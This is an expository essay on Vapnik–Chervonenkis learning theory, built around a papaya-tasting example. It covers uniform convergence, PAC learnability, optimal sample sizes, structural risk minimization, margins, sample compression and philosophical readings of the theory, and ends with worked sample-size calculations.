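The best rule depends on the distribution and not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single rule controls its gap. The full theorem is necessary only for the chosen rule, and only to show that its training error is not far below its true error. A rule whose training error is higher than its true error does no harm unless it is the best rule.

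Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved a stronger form of convergence. When d is finite, the probabilities of a gap above ε have a finite sum over all n. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the largest gap then goes to zero with probability one as the sample grows. For thresholds, this result is the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem.

### The condition for one distribution

The growth function is a worst case over all samples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found the exact condition for a given distribution by averaging over the samples that the distribution produces. They took the base-2 logarithm of the number of labelings the class produces on a random sample of n papayas, and called its expected value, H(n), the entropy of the class. A class that shatters every sample has H(n) = n, or one bit per papaya.

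The number of labelings of a combined sample is at most the product of the numbers for its parts, so H(n)/n approaches some limit c between 0 and 1. Theorem 4 of the 1971 paper proves that the largest gap in the class goes to zero in probability if and only if c = 0.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis show that c = 0 is sufficient by repeating the three steps with the actual number of labelings instead of the maximum. When c = 0, nearly every large set of 2n papayas has at most 2^(ε²n/8) labelings. On those sets, the fraction of bad splits is at most 2·(2/e)^(ε²n/8), which goes to zero as n grows because 2 is less than e.

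The converse is harder to prove. The 1968 announcement only sketches the proof, which by Bottou's count takes seven pages in the 1971 paper and 23 in Vapnik's later book. If c is above zero, a typical set of 2n papayas has so many labelings that, by the counting lemma behind the growth function's dichotomy, the class must shatter a subset containing some fixed fraction q of them. However the 2n papayas are split, some rule mislabels every shattered papaya in the training sample and none in the second sample. Its other mistakes divide almost evenly between the samples, so its two error rates differ by about q. For some positive ε, the probability that the largest gap exceeds ε therefore approaches 1 instead of 0 as n grows.

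A class with infinite dimension can still have convergence for a particular distribution. One example is the earlier class of rules that call a finite list of inputs tasty. On an island where papayas come in only 100 combinations of color and softness, this class produces at most 2¹⁰⁰ labelings of any sample, because identical papayas must get the same label. H(n) therefore never exceeds 100, and c = 0. If color and softness vary continuously, no two papayas are identical, so the class shatters every sample and c = 1.

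### The condition for all distributions

The distribution is unknown, so we can't compute the entropy. Vapnik compares it with two larger quantities: the logarithm of the expected number of labelings, which he calls the annealed entropy, and the logarithm of the growth function. Each gives a condition, which is that the quantity divided by n goes to zero. The condition on the annealed entropy ensures that the probability of a large error shrinks exponentially with n under the given distribution. When Vapnik wrote in 1999, it was not known whether this condition is also necessary for such fast convergence.

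The growth function Π(n) doesn't depend on the distribution, so neither does the condition that ln Π(n)/n approach zero. Since ln Π(n) is either n·ln 2 or at most about d·ln n, the condition holds exactly when the VC dimension d is finite. Vapnik concludes that ERM is consistent for every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Consistent here means that the true error of the chosen rule approaches the lowest in the class.

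This conclusion is correct if one sample size must work for all distributions, but it can fail if we take the distributions one at a time. Suppose papayas come in infinitely many kinds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the class contains every possible rule, so its dimension is infinite. Under any single distribution, finitely many kinds still make up 99.9% of the papayas, and a large enough sample estimates all their frequencies well. The largest gap therefore goes to zero on every island as the sample grows. But the newcomer can't know in advance how large a sample is enough, because it may take ten kinds to make up 99.9% of the papayas on one island and ten billion on another.

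### Vapnik's key theorem

Uniform convergence is enough for ERM to work. Whether it is also necessary matters because the worst rule in a class may be one that no sensible method would choose. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik stresses that uniform convergence over the full class is both necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent. His 1999 overview states this more precisely as the "key theorem" of learning theory. ERM is consistent if and only if one-sided uniform convergence holds, meaning that the largest amount by which any rule's true error exceeds its training error goes to zero as n grows. Vapnik infers that any analysis of ERM has to be a worst-case analysis.

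The theorem depends on a strict definition of consistency. To see why, suppose every papaya on an island is tasty and half of them are soft. The class contains the rule that calls every papaya tasty, and every rule that calls only a finite list of soft papayas tasty. If the measurements are continuous, each list rule has a true error of 1. But one of them lists every soft papaya in the sample, so its training error is only about 1/2, and the largest gap between training and true error in the class stays near 1/2 for every n. ERM still selects the perfect rule unless the sample contains no firm papayas, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

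Vapnik regarded such cases as trivial, because a single outstanding rule makes ERM consistent even though the training errors of the other rules are misleading. His definition excludes these cases by requiring that, after all rules with a true error below any level c are removed, the lowest training error among the remaining rules still approaches their lowest true error. In the example, removing the perfect rule leaves a lowest training error of about 1/2 and a lowest true error of 1, so ERM is not strictly consistent.

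*Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) objects that this definition also excludes problems that are far from trivial. It gives examples of problems that ERM can learn without any uniform convergence, and concludes that uniform convergence is "sufficient, but not at all necessary" for ERM to succeed. The key theorem is therefore weaker than its usual summary. It shows that ERM cannot be strictly consistent without one-sided uniform convergence, but ERM may still find a good rule on a particular problem even when other rules in the class have large gaps.

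### Random labels on a shattered set

A finite VC dimension is necessary for any method, not just ERM, to work for every distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this with what they call the no-free-lunch theorem.

Suppose the class shatters some set of 2n inputs, and the papayas on an island come in only these 2n kinds, all equally common. An independent toss of a fair coin decides the taste of each kind. However the coins land, some rule in the class labels every kind correctly, because the class shatters the set. The newcomer buys n papayas and sees at most n of the kinds. The sample gives no information about the tastes of the other kinds, so any method gets each of them wrong with probability 1/2. At least half the kinds are unseen, so the expected true error is at least 1/4.

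This is an average over all the ways the coins could fall, and at least one way must be at least as bad as the average. So for every learning method there is an island, with fixed tastes and a perfect rule in the class, on which the method's expected error is at least 1/4. If p is the probability that the error on this island is at least 1/8, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this bound to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

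A set of 2n kinds is enough for the proof, but a larger shattered set raises the lower bound on the error. If the set has k times as many kinds as the sample has papayas, the expected error on the worst island is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). As k grows, this bound approaches 1/2, the error rate of pure guessing. Hirata formalized the textbook's theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026) so that a computer could check every step of the proof.

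If d is infinite, the class shatters a set of 2n inputs for every n, so no sample size is large enough for every island. If d is finite, the argument still applies to samples of up to d/2 papayas. In both cases the bad island depends on the method and the sample size, and may be very unlike any real island.

### Learnability

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave a definition of learning that is now standard. A class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some method, given enough examples, picks a rule with true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples must depend only on ε and δ, and it must be enough for every distribution under which some rule in the class is perfect (the realizable case). In the agnostic case there may be no perfect rule, and the method only has to come within ε of the error of the best rule in the class.

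Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's "fundamental theorem of statistical learning" states that six properties of a class are equivalent:

- The class has uniform convergence, with one sample size for all distributions.
- ERM always succeeds in the agnostic case.
- Some method succeeds in the agnostic case.
- Some method succeeds in the realizable case.
- ERM always succeeds in the realizable case.
- The VC dimension is finite.

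Most of the implications have short proofs. Uniform convergence makes ERM succeed, because the chosen rule's error is then within 2ε of the best rule's. If ERM succeeds, then some method does, and a method that succeeds in the agnostic case also succeeds in the easier realizable case. The no-free-lunch argument shows that no method succeeds in the realizable case if the VC dimension is infinite. The only hard step is proving that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, which the 1971 theorem does.

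The equivalence implies that if some method can learn a class under every distribution, then minimizing the training error can too. But the theorem holds only for rules with two labels and for error measured as the share of mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that in some other learning tasks, minimizing the training error fails while a different method succeeds, or learning is possible without uniform convergence. The theorem also sets no limit on computing time, and finding the rule with the lowest training error can be very slow.

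### The optimal sample sizes

The 1971 theorem leads to a sample size of order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε², where ε is how much the chosen rule's true error may exceed that of the best rule. Later work established which parts of this are unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results, which the table gives up to constant factors.

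| Case | Sample size for ERM in the worst case | Sample size for the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic (no assumption) | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Realizable (some rule is perfect) | (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε |

Random labels also explain the different powers of ε. For the realizable case, take d shattered kinds of papaya, make one very common, and let the other d − 1 equally share a total probability of 8ε. If the newcomer sees fewer than half of the rare kinds, guessing the rest gives an expected error of at least 8ε × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2ε. Only about 8εn of the n papayas are rare, so seeing half of the rare kinds requires n to be of order d/ε. For the agnostic case, make all d kinds equally common and let each be tasty with a probability about ε above or below one half. It takes about 1/ε² tastings of a kind to tell whether its probability is above or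 below one half, so all d kinds require about d/ε² tastings.

Learning takes fewer examples when some rule makes no errors, because a rule's training error varies less when its true error is small. In *Principles of Risk Minimization*, Vapnik notes that a bound on the largest gap between training and true error is likely to be determined by rules with a true error near 1/2, where training error varies most, although these are not the rules of interest. He gives a second bound that measures each gap relative to the square root of the true error. For a rule with no training errors, this bound limits the true error to order d·ln(n/d)/n, whereas the general bound gives only the square root of that quantity.

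In the agnostic case, the factor log(1/ε) came from the union bound over labelings. Many labelings of the 2n papayas differ on only a few of them, but the union bound counts each in full, as it did with nearly identical rectangles. Richard Dudley's method of chaining avoids this overcounting by approximating each labeling first from a short list, then from a longer, finer one, and so on. The union bound then applies to the differences between successive approximations. Finer lists have more entries, but the differences are smaller and fluctuate less. David Haussler proved that, for some constant C, a list of at most (C/ε)ᵈ labelings can include, for every labeling, one that agrees with it on all but a share ε of the papayas, however many papayas there are. These tools, together with Michel Talagrand's bounds from 1994, remove the logarithmic factor and show that ERM is optimal.

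In the realizable case, the logarithmic factor is a real weakness of ERM and of every other proper method, meaning one that always outputs a rule from the class. Whether an improper method could do better was a major open problem for decades, according to *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024). Hanneke solved it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), building on ideas of Hans Simon. His method trains many rules on carefully chosen, overlapping parts of the sample and takes their majority vote on each new input. The method is improper because the vote can produce a rule outside the class. For example, the majority vote of three rectangles needn't be a rectangle.

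Hanneke's method needs too many rules to be practical. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging, a standard technique that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is also optimal. Bagging trains each rule on a random resample of the data and takes a majority vote. Larsen showed that the number of resamples only has to grow logarithmically.

In the agnostic case, the labels may be partly random, and the class may contain no perfect rule. Ben-David and colleagues separate these two difficulties by assuming that color and softness fully determine the taste, but possibly by a rule outside the class. The sample size needed then depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. If K is infinite, as it is for rectangles, the sample size still grows like 1/ε², so removing the randomness doesn't help much. If K is finite,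 a sample of order K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε is enough for fixed δ, up to logarithmic factors. The method that achieves this combines ERM with memorization, giving any papaya it has seen before the label that papaya had in the sample.

### Functions with more than two values

These results all concern rules that are either right or wrong about a papaya. If the newcomer predicts sweetness on a scale, the error on each papaya is a number, and the task is to estimate every rule's average error from one sample. For functions with values between −1 and 1, the fat-shattering dimension, which depends on a scale γ, replaces the VC dimension. A class shatters a set of papayas at scale γ if each papaya can be given a threshold so that, however the papayas are then marked high or low, some function in the class is at least γ/2 above the threshold on every high papaya and at least γ/2 below it on every low one.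 The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters at that scale.

A finite dimension at scale γ can't guarantee an error below γ. For example, the class of all functions with values strictly between −γ/2 and γ/2 has dimension zero at this scale, because no two of its functions differ by γ or more on any papaya. Yet for every sample, the class contains a function that, like the memorizing rule, treats the papayas in the sample differently from all others. Its values are close to −γ/2 on the sample and close to γ/2 everywhere else. If the measurements are continuous, its average on the sample differs from its true average by almost γ, however large n is.

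The best guarantee one can hope for is therefore an error of γ + ε from a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². This is the same sample size as for rules with two labels, except that d is now the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. Earlier results had either this sample size with an error of Cγ + ε, for some constant C above 1, or the error γ + ε with extra logarithmic factors in the sample size. In October 2026, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues proved a bound with both this error and this sample size in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*. They also proved that for every γ and d there is a class that needs a sample of this order.

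Their proof still uses a second sample and chaining. The lists of approximating functions can't get closer to the class than about γ/2. The classical chaining bound multiplies this distance by 4, and the second-sample step doubles it again, leaving an error of 4γ that more data can't reduce. The loss arises because each list is chosen separately, so successive approximations of the same function can remain about γ apart. Alon and colleagues choose the lists jointly, so successive approximations get ever closer together. This reduces the factor of 4 to 1, and doubling γ/2 then gives exactly γ. For particular classes the error can be lower than γ + ε, but only if something is known about their dimension at scales finer than γ.

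## What does the theorem justify about learning from data?

Suppose the newcomer buys enough papayas for ε = δ = 0.05, runs ERM over the rectangles and gets a rectangle that mislabels 3% of the training papayas. The theorem doesn't quite justify saying that this rectangle has a 95% chance of mislabeling at most 8% of the island's papayas. The guarantee it does give depends on conditions that the newcomer has to check separately.

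### The conditions of the guarantee

As with finite classes, the newcomer must choose rectangles before tasting anything. If they dislike the fit and switch to half-planes, the growth function has to count the labelings that either class can produce.

The training papayas must be drawn independently from the distribution that the newcomer will face later. Independence can fail even if the source never changes. If all papayas from one tree taste alike, 1,000 papayas from ten trees are evidence about only ten trees, but we would enter them in the formula as 1,000 separate observations. Sterkenburg (2023) points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that describing a real problem in the theory's terms already commits us to assumptions, and that any conclusion depends on how accurate that description is.

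The true error is an average over all papayas, and it counts every mistake equally. If 1% of papayas are green and the rectangle mislabels all of them, these mistakes add only one percentage point to its true error. A rectangle with a low true error can therefore still serve someone badly if they buy only green papayas, or if they would rather throw away ten good papayas than eat a bad one.

The 95% refers to the samples the newcomer might have drawn, not to the rectangle they ended up with. If there were 1,000 islands where half of all papayas were tasty and taste had nothing to do with color or softness, every rectangle on them would have a true error of one half. With one sample from each island, the theorem implies that on average at most 50 samples would be misleading. But any sample that gave a newcomer a training error of 3% would certainly be one of them. How much a low training error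 should reassure us therefore depends on how common such islands are, which the theorem leaves open.

In a second paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) describes two traditional ways to draw a conclusion from the guarantee about the sample in hand. The first, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to argue that either the two error rates are close or something improbable has happened, and that we may reasonably rule out the improbable. The second, in the spirit of Jerzy Neyman, justifies a habit instead of a belief, since someone who always acts as if the error rates were close will be wrong on at most 5% of samples. The same problem of interpretation arises with a held-out test set.

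The theorem limits only the gap between training error and true error. A class with just two rules, "every papaya is tasty" and "no papaya is tasty", has a VC dimension of 1 and a strong guarantee. On an island where half the papayas are tasty, both rules are wrong half the time. The guarantee is still useful there, because it lets the newcomer infer from the high training error that the class is poor.

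### Structural risk minimization

A richer class usually contains a rule with a lower training error, but its bound on the gap between training error and true error is weaker. With a large sample, this weakening is small enough to ignore. Vapnik calls a sample small if it has fewer than 20 examples per unit of VC dimension. For such samples, he and Chervonenkis proposed a second principle, structural risk minimization (SRM), in their 1974 book.

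SRM requires a sequence of classes, each containing the one before, with finite but growing dimensions. For example, let the k-th class consist of the rules that call a papaya tasty if its softness falls in one of at most k intervals. This class has dimension 2k. All the classes together have infinite dimension, so the theorem gives no guarantee for their union. But the newcomer can divide the failure probability δ among the classes. Before seeing the data, they give the k-th class a weight w(k), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and they apply the theorem to that class with w(k)δ in place of δ. By the union bound, the probability that any rule in any class exceeds its limit is still at most δ. The limit on the gap for rules in the k-th class is

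√( 8·(ln Πₖ(2n) + ln(4/δ) + ln(1/w(k))) / n ),

where Πₖ is the growth function of that class. SRM selects the rule for which the sum of the training error and this penalty is lowest. Vapnik calls the sum the guaranteed risk.

Suppose the newcomer has 10,000 papayas, δ is 0.05 and w(k) is 2⁻ᵏ. The table shows the penalties alongside invented training errors.

| Intervals allowed | VC dimension | Lowest training error | Penalty | Sum |
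|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 13.9% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 12% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 11% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 2% | 36.6% | 38.6% |

ERM over the whole sequence would keep adding intervals as long as the training error fell, but SRM stops at two. Choosing among infinitely many classes adds very little to the bound. For two intervals, the weight adds 1.4 to a sum of logarithms of 40.8.

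With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule SRM selects also has a true error no higher than the true error of any other rule in the sequence plus twice that other rule's penalty. The newcomer can't calculate this second bound, because they don't know which rule is best or which class contains it. For the same reason, they can't say in advance how many papayas they need. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this weaker property nonuniform learnability, and show that a class has it exactly when it is a union of a sequence of classes with finite VC dimension. Sterkenburg adds that ERM can't learn any class of infinite VC dimension even in this weaker sense.

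Vapnik's examples of such sequences come from neural networks. One can gradually add units to a layer, smooth the inputs less and less, or raise a limit on the size of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers). In practice, one limits the weights by adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the training error, which is called weight decay. On handwritten and printed digits from the US mail, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples, a network trained by ERM alone had a test error of 5.1%. A form of weight decay reduced the error to 4.1%, smoothing reduced it to 3.95%, and a version of SRM that fits a separate rule near each input reduced it to 3.3%. People's error rate on the same task is about 2.5%. These results suggest that the trade-off is worth making, but they don't test the bound, because Vapnik reports no guaranteed risk for any of the networks.

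### Large margins

Half-spaces in p dimensions have VC dimension p + 1, so every additional measurement weakens the guarantee. Vapnik's way around this was to consider only boundaries that stay well away from the data. Suppose all the inputs lie in a ball of radius R, and a boundary labels only the inputs that are at least a distance Δ, the margin, away from it. Vapnik's theorem limits the VC dimension of this class of boundaries to

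d ≤ min(R²/Δ², p) + 1.

If the margin is a tenth of the radius, d is at most 101, even with a billion measurements per papaya.

This theorem motivates support vector machines. A support vector machine maps each input into a space with very many dimensions and finds the flat boundary there that separates the two labels with the largest margin. A flat boundary in the new space can correspond to a curved one in the original measurements. For polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 measurements, the new space has about a billion dimensions. The method never has to compute a position in this space, because finding and using the boundary requires only inner products between pairs of mapped inputs, which can be computed with a simple function of the original measurements. The boundary depends only on the training inputs closest to it, which are called support vectors.

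Vapnik explains the success of these machines by saying that maximizing the margin selects the subset of boundaries with the smallest VC dimension. But the newcomer can't know the margin before they have the data. They could deal with the unknown value of Δ by listing possible margins in advance and giving each a weight, as in SRM. The greater problem is that the set of boundaries with margin Δ on the sample depends on the sample, so it isn't a class fixed in advance. A new papaya may also fall inside the margin, where the machine gives a label but Vapnik's class doesn't.

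Later margin bounds avoid this problem by fixing the class of all linear functions of limited steepness and using its fat-shattering dimension. At the scale that corresponds to a margin of Δ, this dimension is at most R²/Δ², a bound that doesn't depend on p. However, these margin bounds count any training papaya closer to the boundary than Δ as an error, even if it is on the correct side. A large margin can therefore make up for many dimensions, although Vapnik's theorem alone doesn't establish this.

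### An answer to the problem of induction?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni apply VC theory to the problem of induction in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). The problem is what, if anything, entitles us to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Unlike valid deduction, induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Harman and Kulkarni treat the problem as partly about reliability, which they measure by a method's expected percentage of errors.

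VC theory solves part of the problem in this form, because its guarantee doesn't require the newcomer to assume that a correct rectangle exists or to know how papayas are distributed.

The newcomer does have to assume that future papayas will come from the same distribution as past ones. Strevens, in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), notes that assuming such a fixed regularity already means assuming a kind of uniformity in nature. David Hume argued that we can't justify this assumption by experience without arguing in a circle. VC theory starts from the same assumption, so it doesn't answer Hume's objection.

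Strevens adds that a version of the problem remains even if we grant the regularity. One reason is the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no method learns every rule from a sample of fixed size. The newcomer therefore has to prefer some classes of rules to others before seeing any data, and VC theory doesn't identify which classes contain good rules.

### Popper's falsifiability

Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik write in *Popper, Falsification and the VC-dimension* that Vapnik's 1995 book mentions Karl Popper as an important inspiration. Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation, and that simpler theories are better because they are easier to refute. Similarly, in VC theory, a class that shatters every sample rules out no labelings, but a class of low dimension rules out many, so data can easily refute the claim that one of its rules is perfect.

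Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compare the VC dimension with a similar dimension that Popper defined. In the terms used here, Popper's dimension is the largest number d such that no labeling of any d inputs refutes the class. The class must therefore shatter every set of d inputs, whereas for the VC dimension one set is enough. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, but a labeling of three papayas in a line can refute them, so their Popper dimension is 2.

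The difference is much greater for the one-parameter sine rules, whose VC dimension is infinite. They can't label papayas of softness 1, 2, 3 and 4 as TTNT, so their Popper dimension is at most 3. The class shatters practically every random sample, so a newcomer who buys papayas at random will almost never refute it, even though its low Popper dimension makes it look easy to refute. The VC dimension is therefore more useful for a guarantee about random samples.

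Popper may have had in mind a different activity from the one VC theory describes. A scientist trying to refute a theory chooses the experiment most likely to refute it, and could go looking for papayas of softness 1, 2, 3 and 4. The learner in VC theory takes whatever examples it is given. *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension* (2013) proposes that this difference explains the mismatch. Corfield and colleagues also consider whether Popper anticipated VC theory or described another kind of learning.

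### Occam's razor

In VC theory, a small class of rules has the same guarantee whether its rules are simple or very complicated, so the theory does not by itself justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Textbooks often say it does, on the grounds that there are few short descriptions, so the rules that have them form a small class. Judea Pearl made an argument of this kind in 1978 but, as Sterkenburg recounts, pointed out at once that simplicity was only incidental to it. A rule that is long in one language may also be short in another. Vapnik wrote in 1999 that Occam's razor is "not always correct", and the sine rules show why if simplicity means having few parameters.

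Sterkenburg defends a more limited version, in which simplicity belongs to classes and not to individual rules. A class is simple if it can fit few patterns of data. The VC dimension measures this, and redescribing the rules doesn't change it. Sterkenburg justifies simplicity as a means to an end, because anyone who wants the guarantees of ERM has to keep the class simple, and a simpler class gives stronger guarantees. At the extreme, the class would have a single rule and there would be nothing to learn, so what we know about the problem has to limit how simple we make it. Sterkenburg's second paper extends the argument to SRM, for classes that are too rich for ERM. Anyone who wants SRM's guarantees has to accept a worse fit to the data in exchange for a simpler class. Sterkenburg acknowledges that this step isn't fully proved, because some quite different method might offer similar guarantees.

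Harman and Kulkarni accept the mathematics but prefer to say that SRM balances fit against "something else" rather than simplicity. That choice of word matters little. A more serious objection is that the choice of class, or of the sequence of classes, already contains the inductive assumption. The philosopher John Norton argues that background facts alone justify an induction, and that appeals to simplicity only stand in for those facts. On this view, ordering curves from simple to complex helps only if the processes behind the data tend to produce curves early in the order.

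The mathematics doesn't require the newcomer to order the interval rules by their number of intervals. They could put one particular rule with 37 intervals in the first class, and every step of the SRM argument would still hold. If that rule were the best, this odd order would also give a better guarantee than the natural one. VC theory therefore gives no reason to think that a rule with two intervals is more likely to be true than a rule with 37.

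Sterkenburg replies that a method can be sensible without being a claim about the world. The SRM guarantee holds for any order the newcomer chooses, whether the best rule comes early or late, and with enough data SRM will approach the best rule in the sequence. ERM over all the interval rules at once has no such guarantee. This reply succeeds, but it justifies only having some order and penalizing the later classes. The choice of order is still a bet on the particular problem, as Norton says, and it largely determines how many papayas the newcomer needs.

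### Sample compression

Another connection between learning and simplicity in VC theory concerns what a method does with its sample. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) distinguishes two ways to summarize labelled data. One is to find a short description of a rule that fits the data. The other is to keep a few of the examples and reconstruct a rule from them.

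Rectangles are the standard example of the second way. Suppose some rectangle labels every training papaya correctly. The newcomer gives a friend only the leftmost, rightmost, topmost and bottommost of the tasty papayas, at most four in all. The friend draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. It contains every tasty papaya in the sample, and it contains none of the others because it lies inside the first rectangle. The friend can therefore use it to recover the label of every papaya in the sample.

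Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced this idea in 1986. A sample compression scheme of size k has a compressor, which keeps at most k of the n examples, and a reconstructor, which turns them into a rule that labels the full sample correctly. The scheme must work for every sample, however large, that some rule in the class fits perfectly. The compressor may also send the reconstructor a few extra bits.

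Littlestone and Warmuth proved that compression guarantees learning. Fix which k papayas to keep. The reconstructed rule then depends only on them, so the other n − k papayas are a fresh test. The rest of the proof follows the 1963 bound for finite classes, with the possible choices of papayas to keep in place of the N rules. The probability of ending up with a rule whose true error is above ε is therefore at most

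(C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k))·(1 − ε)^(n−k).

For rectangles, with k = 4 and ε = δ = 0.05, this calculation gives 483 papayas. It uses neither a second sample nor the growth function.

The same argument gives a margin bound that holds even though the newcomer sees the margin only after the data. The perceptron, an early learning method, keeps a vector v that starts at zero. It predicts "tasty" if the inner product of v with the input is positive. Whenever it mislabels a training papaya, it adds the input to v if the papaya was tasty and subtracts it if not. Suppose all inputs have length 1 and some boundary through the origin separates the labels with margin γ. Let u be the vector of length 1 perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the tasty side. Each correction raises the inner product of v and u by at least γ, and raises the squared length of v by at most 1. After M corrections, Mγ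 is at most the length of v, which is at most √M, so M can't exceed 1/γ², regardless of the number of dimensions. The compressor keeps the papayas that led to corrections and records their order, and the reconstructor repeats the corrections. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, cite such schemes as an advantage of compression over descriptions in bits. A single retained papaya can specify any of infinitely many softness thresholds, which a limited number of bits can't do.

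The objection about the choice of class also applies to compression. The two friends must agree on the reconstructor before seeing the data, and they could agree on one that turns an empty message into any rule they like.

### Can every learnable class be compressed?

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked the converse, whether every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a size of order d is enough. Early schemes for general classes kept about d·log n of n examples, so their size grew with the sample. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff found the first scheme of fixed size for general classes. This proved the converse, and so showed that learnability and compressibility are equivalent for rules with two labels, but the scheme's size was exponential in d.

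In November 2026 Cai and colleagues proved that O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits are enough for every class. Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof after the researchers gave it the conjecture with no hints about how to approach it. Its first scheme had a size of about d¹⁶, which it reduced to d⁶, d³ and finally d², ignoring logarithmic factors. The computation cost about $344. The researchers then simplified the proof and connected it to earlier work.

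The reconstructed rule is a weighted vote of rules from the class. The compressor and reconstructor share a ranking of all the rules, fixed before the data arrive. The compressor keeps some papayas without their labels. Rules that classify these papayas identically form a group, and the highest-ranked rule in each group gets a vote. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, m unlabelled papayas produce at most (m + 1)ᵈ voting rules, and the reconstructor needs only these papayas and the ranking to identify them.

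The compressor must also convey the voters' weights. Suppose some weighting gives the wrong label at most a quarter of the vote on every papaya in the sample. A standard procedure can then find weights using a few labelled papayas. It starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the papaya on which the current vote is worst and reduces the weight of every rule that mislabels it. After O(d log d) rounds, the average of the weightings gives the correct label a majority on every papaya in the sample. The compressor keeps the labelled papayas from these rounds, and the reconstructor uses them to repeat the weight updates and averaging.

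The hard part is choosing the unlabelled papayas so that such a weighting exists. The construction starts with one group and all the weight on a perfect rule, which may be far down the ranking. Each round shifts weight toward higher-ranked rules within each group, allowing a little more error on each papaya, and then adds papayas that split the groups. Either the voters soon hold at least a quarter of the total weight, which is enough, or the weight spreads over more groups and its entropy rises by at least a fixed amount. The entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of groups, which by the Sauer–Shelah lemma grows only like d·log m, so the construction ends after O(d log d) rounds, most of which add O(d log d) papayas. Moran and Yehudayoff's size was exponential because it depended on the VC dimension of the dual class, in which papayas and rules swap roles, and that dimension can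 be exponential in d.

The new scheme doesn't reduce the number of examples needed for learning, because the compression argument gives a sample size of about d²/ε, while the best methods need only about d/ε. The scheme's size also doesn't determine how long it takes to compress or reconstruct a sample. The equivalence doesn't extend to every kind of learning, because with infinitely many labels, some learnable classes have no scheme of fixed size.

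Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme of size O(d) remains open. Some classes require at least d examples, and no class is known to require more than d labelled ones. Researchers had hoped to prove the conjecture by enlarging each class to one of a special type known to have a scheme as small as its dimension, but for some classes the enlarged class must have dimension exponential in d. Less is known about proper schemes, which, unlike the vote in the new proof, always return a rule from the class. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved that every class of finite VC dimension has a proper scheme of size exponential in d.

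## How many examples do the bounds ask for on small problems?

Half-planes make a small learning problem, with two measurements, a straight boundary and a VC dimension d of 3. Suppose the newcomer wants to be 95% sure that the training error of every half-plane is within five percentage points of its true error, so ε and δ are both 0.05. The 1971 theorem guarantees this as soon as 4·Π(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8) is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

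n ≥ (8/ε²)·(ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ)) = 3,200·(ln Π(2n) + 4.38).

The sample size n appears on both sides, so we start with a guess, calculate the right-hand side and use the result as the next guess. With the Sauer–Shelah bound in place of Π(2n), a guess of 100,000 gives 125,467, which gives 127,645, and the guesses settle at about 127,800. The newcomer needs only 738 papayas to test one half-plane that a friend has already drawn. Choosing the half-plane after seeing the data therefore multiplies the required sample size by 173.

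With too few examples, the theorem guarantees nothing at all. Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality is informative only if its right-hand side is below 1 when ε = 1. If we replace Π(2n) with (2en/d)ᵈ and ignore the factor of 4, this condition becomes

n/d > 8·ln(2e·n/d),

which requires n/d to be at least about 44. With fewer than 44 examples per unit of VC dimension, the bound is vacuous for every ε. Beyond that point it improves slowly. For large d, limiting the gap to 50 percentage points takes about 230 examples per unit of dimension, and limiting it to five points takes about 39,000.

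### Where the examples go

The table shows how the sample size for half-planes changes as we tighten parts of the calculation, with ε = δ = 0.05 throughout.

| Calculation | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1971 theorem, with the 1971 limit on the growth function | 177,600 |
| 1971 theorem, with the Sauer–Shelah bound | 127,800 |
| 1971 theorem, with the exact count for half-planes | 91,600 |
| Vapnik's later version, with the exact count | 9,700 |
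| Hoeffding's inequality, for one rule fixed in advance | 738 |

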